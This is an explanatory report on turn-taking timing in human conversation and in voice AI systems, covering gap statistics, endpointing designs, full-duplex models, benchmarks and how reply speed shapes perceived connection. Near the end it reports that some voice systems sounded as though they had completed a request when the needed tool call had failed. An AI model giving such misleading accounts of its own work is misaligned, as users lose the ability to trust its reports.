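# Human-like conversational timing in voice AI and its effects on trust and persuasion

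## How people take turns in conversation

Conversational timing is the pattern of silences, overlaps and small signals that people use to take turns speaking. In ordinary talk, people answer each other within about a quarter of a second, and voice AI (software that converses aloud) now comes close to that speed. It is an open question whether such timing leads people to see the machine as human, think it sincere, trust its answers and change their minds more easily. This report covers human timing first because listeners are already used to it when they hear a machine reply.

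### The units and the measure

A turn is a stretch of talk by one speaker before another takes over. It can be a single word or a long story. A silence between two speakers' turns is a gap, while a silence within one speaker's turn is a pause. If the next speaker starts before the previous one has finished, the turns overlap. A backchannel is a short signal of attention, such as "mhmm" or "yeah", that a listener gives while the other person keeps the turn. Linguists often do not count backchannels as turns (Meyer, 2023, *Timing in Conversation*).

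Researchers usually put gaps and overlaps on one scale, the floor transfer offset, which is the time the reply starts minus the time the previous turn ends. A positive value is a gap and a negative value is an overlap.

The book chapter *Universal Properties of Interaction* includes a transcript in which one person asks "You wan' me bring you anything?", the other declines after 0.4 seconds, and the first says "Okay". The 0.4 seconds is from the transcript, but the other times here are made up to show the arithmetic. If the question ends at 1.4 seconds and the reply starts at 1.8, the offset is 1.8 − 1.4 = +0.4 seconds, a gap of 400 milliseconds (ms). If the reply ends at 2.9 seconds and the "Okay" starts at 2.8, the offset is 2.8 − 2.9 = −0.1 seconds, an overlap of 100 ms. A silence in the middle of the second speaker's reply would be a pause, which the measure does not include.

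A silence is a pause if the same speaker continues and a gap if someone else speaks next, so nobody can tell which it is from the silence alone while it lasts.

### Rules for who speaks next

The standard account of how people manage this comes from three sociologists working with tape recordings of everyday talk, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. Speakers build turns out of units: a sentence, a clause, a phrase, sometimes one word. Listeners can usually tell what kind of unit is under way and roughly what it will take to finish it. The point where a unit could be complete is a "transition-relevance place", and three options apply there in a fixed order:

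1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, for example by asking them a question, that person has both the right and the obligation to speak.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may carry on.

If the current speaker continues, the same options apply again at the next point where the turn could end. Nobody sets the order or length of turns in advance, unlike in an organised debate.

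Since the current speaker's option to continue comes last, silences before the same person resumes should be longer than silences before someone else takes over. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports that they were about 140 ms longer in one large sample. Under these rules, overlaps should also be common but short. They can happen when two people who both want the turn each try to start first, or when a speaker adds words to a turn that already sounded complete, such as the "please sir" after "What's yer name again", and the answer may already have begun. These overlaps end quickly because they occur where one of the two speakers was about to stop anyway.

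Levinson and Torreira tested this on 348 American telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. One person was speaking 77% of the time, neither 19.2%, and both 3.8%. About 30% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap, most commonly lasting around 100 ms. They examined 200 overlaps by hand and found a backchannel or a brief word of agreement in 73% of them. A listener who says "mhmm" over someone else's sentence is passing up the chance to speak, so most simultaneous talk on the telephone is not interruption in the ordinary sense.

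### How long the gap is

Anthropologists had long reported that some cultures leave long silences between speakers and others almost none. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, tested this in ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. They filmed everyday conversation and measured the offset between yes/no questions and their responses. Restricting the comparison to questions was sensible because a question, unlike a passing remark, calls for a reply.

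The average offset was 208 ms, a figure given in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and speakers of all ten languages tended to avoid overlap and keep silences short. Each language's average fell within about 250 ms of the mean across languages. Levinson and Torreira list the averages:

| Language | Average offset (ms) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 |
| Tzeltal (Mexico) | 67 |
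| Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | 71 |
| Dutch | 108 |
| Korean | 182 |
| English | 236 |
| Italian | 309 |
| Lao | 419 |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (Namibia) | 423 |
| Danish | 468 |

Some of the spread comes from counting nods and other visible responses as replies. Japanese listeners nod early and often, which helps explain the 7 ms figure for Japanese. In every language studied, people confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, and they answered faster when the questioner was looking at them. Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so used to the tempo of their own language that a difference of a fifth of a second strikes them as a different style of conversation.

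Later figures extend the range found in those ten languages in both directions. The review *Human turn-taking development* cites a comparison of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld that found an average of only 59 ms. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 750 ms across 62 question-and-answer pairs in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, which is well above the slowest of the ten. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but "about 200 ms" is best read as a typical value for answers to simple questions, with real variation around it.

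The timing of turns varies much more within a single conversation than between languages. Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, measured every change of speaker in three sets of recordings: Dutch telephone and face-to-face conversations, and Scottish English and Swedish pairs working through a map-reading task. The median offset was between 110 and 130 ms in all three, but the standard deviations ranged from 661 to 1,182 ms. About 40% of the changes were overlaps, and 18–30% had a gap of more than half a second. In fewer than 1%, the gap or overlap was 10 ms or less.

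Heldner and Edlund took this as evidence against the idea that speakers aim for no gap and no overlap. Levinson and Torreira replied that 10 ms is far too strict a test, since later work by Heldner found that listeners do not notice a gap or an overlap shorter than about 120 ms. That seems right, but the timings still vary too much to fit any single target, whether zero or 200 ms. A machine that always answered after exactly 200 ms would match the typical human gap, but its timing would still not seem very human.

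Some of the causes of the spread are known. Gaps grow with the difficulty of the task and shrink in arguments. People adjust their gaps to those of whoever they are talking to. Most of the studies that compare the two also find shorter gaps when speakers cannot see each other, which is the usual situation with voice AI. And people read meaning into a gap: a slow answer to an invitation sounds like a refusal on its way, as Corps (2023) explains in *Why is responding quickly important in conversation?*

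### Planning a reply while listening

A 200 ms gap is too short to prepare a reply. In laboratory tasks, people take about 600 ms to start naming a picture. Levinson and Torreira attribute roughly 175 ms of this to settling on the concept, 75 ms to finding the word and 350 ms to preparing its sounds and the movements that produce them. People take about 1,500 ms to start describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball. Even a single vowel prepared in advance takes close to 200 ms to produce in response to a signal. Someone who waited for the other person to stop before preparing an answer would therefore leave a gap several times longer than people actually do.

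To explain the short gap between turns, Levinson and Torreira propose that listeners plan their reply while the other person is still talking. Listeners begin planning as soon as they recognise what the speaker is doing (asking, offering, complaining) and roughly what it is about. They hold the reply back until they detect signs that the turn is about to end, and then launch it. In this model, the gap contains only the launch of the reply.

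Bögels, Magyari and Levinson used a quiz to test when people start planning a reply. Participants could work out the answer early in some questions ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and only at the last words in others ("Which character from the famous movies is also called 007?"). They answered the first kind about 300 ms sooner. Their brain activity showed signs of speech planning within half a second of the answer becoming available, even when the question hadn't finished. This is fairly direct evidence that people plan while they listen.

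Even with the early clue, participants in the quiz took an average of 650 ms to answer, around three times the usual conversational gap. Meyer attributes the delay to interference between listening and planning, which compete for attention and draw on the same store of words. She also describes an experiment in which people did not plan as early as they could have, but waited until their partner had nearly finished, probably to avoid holding a finished sentence in memory. When questions in another experiment had very predictable endings, however, answers came just over 200 ms after the question.

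People can also make it easier to reply quickly by planning only the first word or two and working out the rest while talking, or by opening with a filler such as "um" or "let me see", which holds their turn while they prepare the answer. The resulting speech is fast but often halting, which Meyer takes as a sign that speakers care more about starting promptly than speaking fluently.

There is another reason to be careful with the 200 ms figure. In *Overrated gaps*, Corps, Knudsen and Meyer (2022) found that many of the segments researchers had treated as turns were only one or two words long, too short for anyone to have planned a full reply during them. Often the next speaker was not replying to that segment but continuing something they had already begun. In the German recordings, joining such continuations to the speech they belonged to raised the average turn from 2 seconds to 6. That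 leaves plenty of time for planning, but it also means that some of the very short "gaps" in the statistics come from two people talking in parallel. People do answer quickly, but the averages make their speed seem a little more remarkable than it is.

### How listeners know that a turn is ending

If the reply is ready, the remaining problem is when to release it. Listeners draw on grammar, intonation and meaning.

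The evidence for grammar comes from an experiment in which de Ruiter and colleagues played people turns from Dutch conversations and asked them to press a button at the moment they expected each turn to end. Flattening the pitch did not affect their accuracy, but masking the words while keeping the pitch made them much less accurate. The researchers concluded that listeners need the words and their structure to predict the end of a turn, and that intonation is neither necessary nor sufficient.

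That conclusion went too far. Bögels and Torreira recorded questions such as "So you're a student?" and "So you're a student at Radboud University?". The word "student" is longer and reaches a higher pitch when it ends the question. When they spliced that version into the long question, listeners often pressed the button too early. When they instead cut the long question off after "student", so that the grammar was complete but the final intonation was missing, listeners pressed about 400 ms after the sound stopped, as if waiting to be sure, compared with about 100 ms when the final intonation was present. De Ruiter and colleagues had removed only the pitch, so their listeners could still use the lengthened last syllables.

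Listeners need meaning to judge whether a turn is over, because a turn can be complete in both grammar and intonation and still continue. Someone who says that a friend was on the phone to her mother, and then that she got off the phone very upset, has produced several finished sentences, but a listener who recognises a story says "mm hm" and waits for the rest. Meaning can also reverse what an intonation pattern usually signals. In English, a level final tone normally signals that the speaker will go on, but in "Are you leaving, or…?" it signals that the other person can speak. Face to face, listeners can also use visible signs, such as hands coming to rest after a gesture.

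Heldner and Edlund argue that people could simply be reacting to silence in the 41–45% of speaker changes where the gap is longer than 200 ms. Levinson and Torreira answer that this threshold is too low. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences of up to 180 ms, so a listener needs about 200 ms just to recognise that speech has stopped. Choosing between just two prepared responses takes another 350 ms. Reacting to silence would therefore take about 550 ms, but 70–82% of speaker changes happen in under 500 ms.

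This rules out waiting for silence as the main way people time their replies. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that people react to the sound of the last syllables, and Levinson and Torreira's own model has listeners start their replies in response to such cues. The two positions are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests, since Heldner and Edlund accept that people predict what others are going to say but doubt that they predict exactly when it will end.

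### Talking to a machine

In a conversation between a person and a machine, response latency is the time from the end of the person's speech to the first sound of the machine's reply. People can treat a machine like a person in some ways but not others, so the effect of latency on each of these reactions is a separate question.

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Social presence is the sense that someone is there with you. Short, Williams and Christie developed the idea in the 1970s to compare telephone and video calls with meeting in person. A caller can feel this presence strongly and still know that the voice belongs to a program.

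Trust can similarly be divided into affective trust, which comes from feeling cared for or understood, and cognitive trust, which comes from judging the other to be competent and accurate. A person might find a voice assistant warm but doubt its arithmetic. Reliance means acting on a machine's advice, not just saying that one trusts it. People who rate an assistant highly on a questionnaire may still look up the dose of a medicine themselves. Persuasion is a measured change in belief, attitude or behaviour caused by a message or conversation. An experiment that finds that timing affects one of these does not establish that it affects the others.

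The best-known reason to expect timing to matter for machines is the "computers as social actors" account, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1990s. They held that people automatically apply social rules to computers that give off enough social cues, even while denying that computers deserve such treatment. In one of their experiments, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when they gave it on a different machine, much as people are kinder about a colleague to their face. Reeves and Nass brought this work together in *The Media Equation* (1996).

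If this account holds for timing, a prompt reply or a well-placed "mhmm" could trigger social responses even in someone who knows they are talking to software. Telling users that the voice is artificial would then not be enough to remove the effect.

The main challenge is that the original findings may be out of date. Evelien Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and found no sign that people were still polite to them. She suggested that the account may hold only for technology that is new to its users. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) had already argued that people who grow used to talking with machines develop habits specific to machines, instead of applying the ones they use with each other. Neither argument settles the question for voice AI, which is newer than the desktop computer and sounds far more human. But if people do have separate expectations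 of machines, they may infer little from a fast reply, because they have always expected computers to be quick.

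## How voice AI decides when to speak

Silence alone does not show a machine or a human listener whether a speaker has finished. Endpointing is a system's decision that the user has finished. Until recently, most voice assistants waited for that decision before starting on a reply. This explains their two most familiar faults, long gaps and interrupting people who pause to think.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs the company has used for ChatGPT's voice feature. The first was a chain of separate models. The second was a single speech model that worked turn by turn. The current version is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Other companies use the same three designs, and the delay comes from a different place in each.

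### A chain of three models

The chain, also called a cascade, connects a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. A reply takes five steps:

1. The user's device sends sound to a server, where a detector watches for the end of the turn.
2. The recogniser turns the speech into text. It does most of this while the user is talking and finishes once the detector has decided that the turn is over.
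3. The language model reads the text and starts writing an answer.
4. The synthesiser turns the first words into sound while the language model writes the rest.
5. The server sends the sound back to the device.

A voice agent's parts can come from different companies. In July 2026, for example, Deepgram's standard voice agent combined the company's own speech recogniser and synthesiser with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, according to the *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers.

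The times below are illustrative, but they show how the delays add up.

| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Silence before the system decides that the user has finished | 600 |
| Finishing the transcript | 100 |
| First words from the language model | 300 |
| First sound from the synthesiser | 150 |
| Network, both directions | 100 |
| **Response latency** | **1,250** |

The typical human gap is about 200 ms, so this machine takes roughly six times as long. Nearly half of its delay is spent waiting for silence. Removing that wait would leave 650 ms, which is what people averaged in the quiz experiment when they could work out the answer early. A language model that answered instantly would still leave 950 ms. The 300 ms allowed for the model is already optimistic for the largest models, which often need a second or more.

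A chain can also prepare its reply early, as people do. Suppose the language model starts on an answer after only 200 ms of silence, and the system discards it if the user goes on talking. The first sound is then ready 750 ms after the user stops (200 + 100 + 300 + 150). The 600 ms threshold has passed by then, so the user hears the reply at 850 ms instead of 1,250. However, the system wastes computation every time the user was only pausing.

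The chain also discards tone and pacing, which are among the signals human listeners use to judge whether a turn is ending. The language model never receives them because a transcript leaves them out, as Uberti and Malkani (2026) point out in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, their account of OpenAI's voice engineering.

The design is still competitive. Artificial Analysis ranked 21 systems by the preferences of people who had talked to them, and a chain from ElevenLabs came fifth, ahead of several of OpenAI's single speech models. Given the margin of error, its rank could be anywhere from fourth to eighth.

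### Waiting for silence

The simplest form of endpointing is a timer. A detector labels each instant of sound as speech or not speech. The timer starts when speech stops and resets if speech resumes. When the timer reaches a set threshold, the system treats the turn as over.

Suppose a caller reading out a phone number pauses for 700 ms between two groups of digits. With a silence threshold of 600 ms, the system interrupts partway through the number. With a threshold of 1,000 ms, it lets the caller finish, but every later reply, even to a plain "yes", starts at least a second after the caller stops speaking, although the longer wait helps only on turns that contain a long pause.

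No silence threshold solves this problem, because pauses within a speaker's turn overlap in length with gaps between speakers and tend to be longer. A threshold that outlasts most pauses is therefore longer than most human gaps. A machine that relies on silence alone can reply as fast as a person only if it often interrupts.

OpenAI says its earlier turn-based models could mistake background noise or a brief pause for the end of a turn. This presumably most affects people who pause often, such as language learners and anyone trying to remember a number.

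A better detector also considers what the user has said and how. Erik Ekstedt and Gabriel Skantze, speech researchers at KTH in Stockholm, built two well-known models of this kind. TurnGPT (2020) uses the words to estimate, after each one, how likely the turn is to end there. "I'd like a table for" is clearly unfinished, while "I'd like a table for two" could be complete, but the words alone don't rule out that the user will add "on Friday". Their later approach, voice activity projection (2022), works from the sound of both speakers, so it can use intonation and rhythm to predict which of them will be talking over the next two seconds.

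A system can use such a prediction to adjust its timer. For example, it might wait 200 ms when the turn seems complete and 1,000 ms when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of true endings, the average wait at the end of a turn is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 360 ms, and the total in the table falls from 1,250 to 1,010 ms. But when the system mistakes a pause for an ending, it now cuts in after only 200 ms.

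Prediction therefore improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Uberti and Malkani add that earlier voice systems used tiny models to detect the end of a turn, and that the much larger language model could start only after that detection. The language model was the part of the system best able to interpret the conversation, but it wasn't used to decide when to speak.

### A single speech model

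The second design replaces the three models with one that takes in speech and produces speech. It can pick up tone and hesitation and does not have to wait for a transcript, but it still needs a detector to signal when to begin. If the model takes 300 ms to produce its first sound, the total delay in the example becomes 600 + 300 + 100 = 1,000 ms, and the wait for silence now makes up 60% of it.

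The best-known response times for this design come from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which reports a minimum of 232 ms and an average of 320 ms and describes these as similar to human response time in conversation. GPT-4o was the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based version of ChatGPT's voice feature.

The 320 ms average is hard to reconcile with a detector that relies on silence, because a system that waits 400 ms can't respond an average of 320 ms after the user stops speaking. Either the detector was much faster than the thresholds discussed above, or OpenAI started timing after the wait, which seems more likely. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists 1.49 seconds for the December 2024 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to developers, more than four times OpenAI's own figure. The comparison isn't strict, because outsiders tested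 a later version over the internet.

Turn-based models have since become much better at reasoning, but reasoning can delay their replies. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released to developers in May 2026, took 1.12 seconds to produce sound at its lowest reasoning effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The extra effort raised its score on a test of spoken reasoning questions from 71.8% to 96.6%. Artificial Analysis now lists 1.14 seconds for the high setting, about half the earlier figure. An online service can become faster or slower as the company changes its servers, even if the model stays the same.

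### Listening and speaking at the same time

The French research lab Kyutai released Moshi in 2024 and billed it as the first real-time full-duplex spoken large language model, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Moshi divides time into 80 ms steps. At each step it takes in the newest slice of the user's audio, along with everything both sides have said so far, and produces the next slice of its own audio, which can be silence. Moshi has no separate endpointing stage. Its turn begins when it produces speech instead of silence, which it can do at any step, even while the user is talking.

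Kyutai reported that its Moshi model had a latency of 160 ms in theory and about 200 ms in practice, which matches the typical gap between turns in human conversation. But Moshi was not a capable assistant. It answers only 4.4% of the questions correctly in Artificial Analysis' test of spoken reasoning, where the best current models score above 99%. Moshi must produce sound every 80 ms, which leaves little time for reasoning.

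Full-duplex models also fail in their own ways. At any step, the model can mistakenly speak during a pause, stay silent after a question, or stop talking because the user said "mhmm". The design doesn't guarantee good timing, so the model has to learn it from examples. A turn-based system can also receive a block of sound slightly late without the user noticing, but Uberti and Malkani explain that in a continuous system, any delay in transport or computation can become an audible break.

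OpenAI launched GPT-Live, which uses this design, in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, when more than 150 million people a week were already using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool (an outside program such as a web search). It gives backchannels such as "mhmm" while the user talks and can stay quiet while the user thinks.

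GPT-Live gets around Moshi's weakness by handing hard questions to a second, larger model. According to Uberti and Malkani, the server opens a session with the larger model when a conversation starts and loads the conversation so far, so that the model has already processed it when a request comes. If the user asks something difficult, the voice model passes the question on, keeps talking, and works the answer into the conversation when it arrives. Sound travels on a separate path, so a slow search delays the result but doesn't interrupt the voice.

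At launch the larger model was GPT-5.5. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* gives OpenAI's results on a test of finding obscure facts on the web. GPT-Live answered 75.2% of the questions with the larger model's help, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode. The arrangement resembles a person saying "let me see" while working out an answer. In both cases, an opening phrase can cover a delay of a second or two but not ten, and Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model can't hide an arbitrarily slow response.

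### Newer systems

OpenAI made GPT-Live available to other developers on 10 September 2026 and lets them choose which model works in the background, including GPT-6 Astra. Five days later, Google released Gemini 3.8 Live and a version that reasons for longer, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) describe them as Google's most advanced live dialogue models, "built for natural conversation".

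Phonic, a start-up that makes voice agents for businesses, followed with Phonic-1 in October. Phonic's *The speech-to-speech model company* advertises replies in 600 ms, "as fast as a person", and says Phonic-1 is the only speech-to-speech model that can call tools while the caller is still speaking. OpenAI says GPT-Live can choose to call a tool at any moment, which makes the second claim doubtful.

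Google and Phonic have already gone further. Artificial Analysis now lists Gemini 4 Live and Phonic 1.1, and the table gives its figures for these and some other systems. Time to first audio is its measure of response latency. Turn-taking is the score on part of the benchmark Full Duplex Bench, and reasoning is the share of spoken reasoning questions answered correctly. The brackets after GPT-Live-1 give the background model and its reasoning effort.

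| System | Time to first audio (s) | Turn-taking (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 0.39 | 94.5 | 98.3 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 0.61 | – | 98.9 |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 0.80 | – | 99.5 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 | 96.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 1.24 | 97.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 1.34 | 94.9 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 1.35 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
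| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 8.83 | 98.9 | 99.7 |

Artificial Analysis measured a response time of 610 ms for Phonic 1, close to Phonic's figure of 600 ms. However, "as fast as a person" is inaccurate, because 600 ms is about three times the typical human gap. *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) reports response cycles of under 500 ms for Gemini 3.8 Live's interface, but Artificial Analysis measured more than twice that for both versions.

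Gemini 4 Live is the most striking entry because it combines a latency of 0.39 seconds with near-perfect reasoning scores. This weakens the idea that faster voice models must give worse answers. However, only three of the 40 entries with a latency figure are under half a second, and the median is 1.14 seconds. Some of these entries are the same model at different settings.

### How researchers measure timing

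Latency does not measure whether the machine was right to speak. Full Duplex Bench, which Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests this by playing recorded speech to a model and examining its response. A good model stays silent when the recorded speaker pauses mid-sentence, takes the turn when the speaker has finished, and stops talking to respond to a real interruption. A later version adds sounds that should not stop the model, such as a listener's "yeah", a remark to someone else in the room, or background voices.

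A system can score well on such a test by correctly judging whose turn it is, yet still respond far too slowly for conversation. StepAudio 3 Realtime has the best turn-taking score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard but takes almost nine seconds to produce a sound.

OpenAI's results also show a larger benefit from full-duplex design than independent results do. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports an improvement of 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench over GPT-Realtime-2.1, its turn-based predecessor, and much lower latency. In Artificial Analysis' results, GPT-Realtime-2.1 scores 92.7% or 95.7% on turn-taking, depending on its reasoning effort, and GPT-Live-1 scores 94.9% or 97.3%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 also produces its first sound slightly sooner than GPT-Live-1, after 0.97 to 1.21 seconds.

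Both sets of results could be correct. Artificial Analysis runs only a subset of the benchmark, and a turn-based model already scores 95.7% on it, which leaves no room for a 30-point gain. The omitted parts may be where full-duplex models do best. The latency figures may differ because GPT-Live responds quickly in small talk but more slowly when it uses its background model. The 30-point gain is OpenAI's own result, and no one outside the company has yet run the full comparison.

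When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its overall index of speech models in June, turn-taking made up a third of the score. According to *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese version of its methodology, the index now has four equal parts, none of which is turn-taking: reasoning, simulated customer-service tasks, user preference, and success at tasks with real users. Phonic 1.1 leads the index without having a turn-taking score. A voice model's top ranking is therefore weak evidence about its timing.

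Live conversations are a more realistic test. OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. They rated turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, and said which system they preferred overall. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that they preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2%. The conversations were long enough for bad timing to become annoying, which a short demonstration might hide. But OpenAI had also remastered the voices and connected GPT-Live to a stronger model, so it's unclear how much of the preference came from timing. The test also compared GPT-Live only with OpenAI's own older product.

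OpenAI reports that its customer Speak, which makes a language-learning app, found in early evaluations that GPT-Live-1 cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. Language learners often pause mid-sentence, so the design should help them more than most users. The result is promising, but it probably wouldn't carry over to users who pause less.

Artificial Analysis runs an independent live test, described in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026). Paid participants talk separately with two unnamed systems about the same task, such as ordering takeout, and choose the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis combines the votes into a rating for each system. In August, systems that replied sooner generally had higher ratings, and Artificial Analysis suggested that responsiveness contributes to preference.

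The newer ratings fit that pattern less well. Gemini 4 Live is three times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Live, but Artificial Analysis rates it 949 and Gemini 3.8 Live 1,063. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its high setting also scores 1,063, though it takes almost three seconds to reply. Participants hear a system's voice, wording and mistakes along with its timing, so even a strong correlation between speed and ratings across products would not show how people would react if one system became faster and nothing else changed.

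### The remaining distance from human timing

The best systems now respond almost as fast as people on average. Gemini 4 Live's 0.39 seconds would fall between the averages for Italian and Lao in the ten-language comparison. That comparison used simple questions, and people take longer to answer harder ones, so the fastest systems may already be quicker than people on those. But most systems still take about a second, and engineers don't necessarily aim for a fifth of a second. Uberti and Malkani describe their goal as "sub-second responsiveness".

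Vendors' averages can also make a system seem faster than it is, because they measure the time to the first sound of a reply, which may not be the start of the answer. If a system says "let me check" after 300 ms, as a person might use a filler, and gives the answer five seconds later, its latency by this measure is 300 ms.

Timing matters most during tool calls, such as web searches or bookings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that ChatGPT's previous voice mode could start a web search only after the user had finished speaking, even when it could have begun earlier. GPT-Live and Phonic-1 can start sooner and keep talking in the meantime, but this doesn't make the search or booking itself any faster. Smooth conversation can also hide a failure. In some conversations that Artificial Analysis reviewed, the system sounded as though it had completed the request when the necessary tool call had not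 succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting led the preference ranking in August but completed only 74.6% of its tasks, compared with 94.7% for the system with the highest completion rate.

The largest difference is in variation. Heldner and Edlund's recordings showed that human timings vary widely around their average. Artificial Analysis publishes only one latency figure for each model, so readers can't tell whether its reply times are steady or vary as a person's do. The original version of Full Duplex Bench gets a little closer by comparing the timing of a model's backchannels with that of human listeners. No published results for 2026 systems compare the full spread of their reply times with that of humans.

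Voice systems also vary in how quickly they respond, but for different reasons than people do. People slow down because a question is hard or because they are about to refuse. When OpenAI ran GPT-Live silently alongside its old system before launch, Uberti and Malkani found that delay grew when a supporting component became overloaded and when a session ran on servers far from the user. A voice system may therefore refuse one request instantly, then respond slowly to a trivial one because a server is busy.

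## What people infer from a delayed reply

People treat the gap before a reply as evidence about the speaker, because the speaker is usually the cause of the delay. Researchers have studied how the gap affects judgments of how connected two speakers are, how willing someone is to grant a request, and whether an answer is sincere. In all the experiments described here, people judge other people. The experiments on connection and willingness mostly vary the gap by hundreds of milliseconds, while those on sincerity use delays of one to fifteen seconds.

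### Connection

The main evidence on connection comes from Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*. They divided 66 students at Dartmouth College in the United States into six single-sex groups of eleven. Each student was to talk for ten minutes with every other member of their group, about anything they liked. Eight of the planned conversations did not take place, which left 322, most of them between strangers. After each conversation, the students rated how much they had enjoyed it, then watched a recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment.

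Students enjoyed conversations with shorter average gaps more and felt more connected in them. When the average gap was one standard deviation longer, connection was 0.28 standard deviations lower. Partners also tended to feel more connected to students who were quick with everyone, and that relationship was more than twice as strong, at 0.63. Across 30-second stretches of each conversation, the figure was only 0.03. Timing can therefore be used to infer something about a whole conversation or a person's general manner, but almost nothing about how connected two people feel in any particular half-minute.

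Students felt more connected when their conversation partner replied quickly, but the speed of their own replies had no clear effect. This fits the idea that a quick reply shows someone has been listening.

Twenty-two of the students returned for 65 conversations with close friends. Friends rated their conversations so highly that the researchers could usefully compare only moments within a conversation, not whole conversations. At moments when replies came faster, friends again felt more connected, but the link was still weak, at 0.07.

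These results don't show that quick replies cause a feeling of connection. People who like each other may answer faster, and an easy topic could make a conversation both quick and pleasant. To separate timing from everything else, Templeton and colleagues took short clips from six of the conversations, each about 23 seconds long with around ten turns, and made three versions of each. One version kept the original gaps, which averaged 279 ms. Another cut every gap to a fifth of its length, for an average of 56 ms, and the third doubled every gap, for an average of 557 ms. They recruited 450 people online, who heard all six clips, each in a randomly chosen version.

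Listeners thought the speakers had enjoyed the conversation most in the fast version and least in the slow one. They also rated the speakers as most connected in the fast version, although the original and slow versions did not differ reliably on that question. Because the words, voices, intonation and topic were the same in every version, and listeners were assigned to versions at random, the difference in ratings can be attributed to the gaps. The effect was modest, with average ratings of the fast and slow versions differing by less than ten points on a 100-point scale.

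The experiment supports a causal claim only about onlookers. Participants listened to recorded conversations rather than taking part in them, and the editing changed both speakers' gaps together, so the experiment cannot show how people feel when their own partner starts replying faster. The Stanford dissertation *Don't hesitate! The length of inter-turn gaps influences observers' interactional attributions* reports four experiments with the same limit. Observers listened to recorded questions and answers, and the length of the gap influenced how they judged the speakers' engagement with each other.

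### Quick replies as an honest signal

Templeton and colleagues call a fast reply an "honest signal", biologists' term for a signal that is hard to fake. The typical gap between speakers is much shorter than the time people need to plan even one word, so they argue that a reply within 250 ms is too fast for the speaker to have timed it deliberately. Speakers can reply that quickly only if they have followed what the other person was saying and predicted where it was going. Templeton told PsyPost that "you probably can't suddenly decide to try to respond faster" to make someone feel connected (*How fast you respond to someone during conversation is a signal of*, 2022).

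This claim is too strong even for people. They may be unable to time a single reply to within a fifth of a second, but they can decide to pay closer attention or jump in sooner, and they can open with "yeah" or "well" before they have planned the rest. Speed also doesn't always come from understanding. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that quick replies in an argument may show that two people are not listening to each other.

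The argument fails for a machine whose developers can set its timing. They choose how long a silence the system waits for before replying, and a full-duplex model can begin a reply at almost any moment, whether or not it has worked out an answer. A system that regularly answers within 200 ms without interrupting must still be good at predicting when people will finish speaking, but that ability is much narrower than understanding what they mean and unrelated to caring about them.

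The experiment with the edited clips shows that technology can fake the signal. The researchers created the 56 ms gaps with audio software, and listeners still took them as a sign of connection.

### Long gaps between friends

In *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023) used the same recordings to check whether long gaps suggest a lack of connection, as short gaps may suggest connection. They counted any gap over two seconds as long and compared 261 conversations between strangers with the 65 between friends.

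Friends had more long gaps than strangers did. Strangers felt less connected as a long gap approached, and their ratings fell further afterwards. Friends felt more connected as a long gap approached and showed no reliable change afterwards. These shifts were larger for longer gaps.

Three research assistants then watched 100 clips of long gaps without knowing that some of the pairs were friends and others strangers. They found the strangers' gaps more awkward, especially the longest ones. Strangers were also more likely to change the subject afterwards. Friends laughed more during the gap, and their laughter seemed more genuine.

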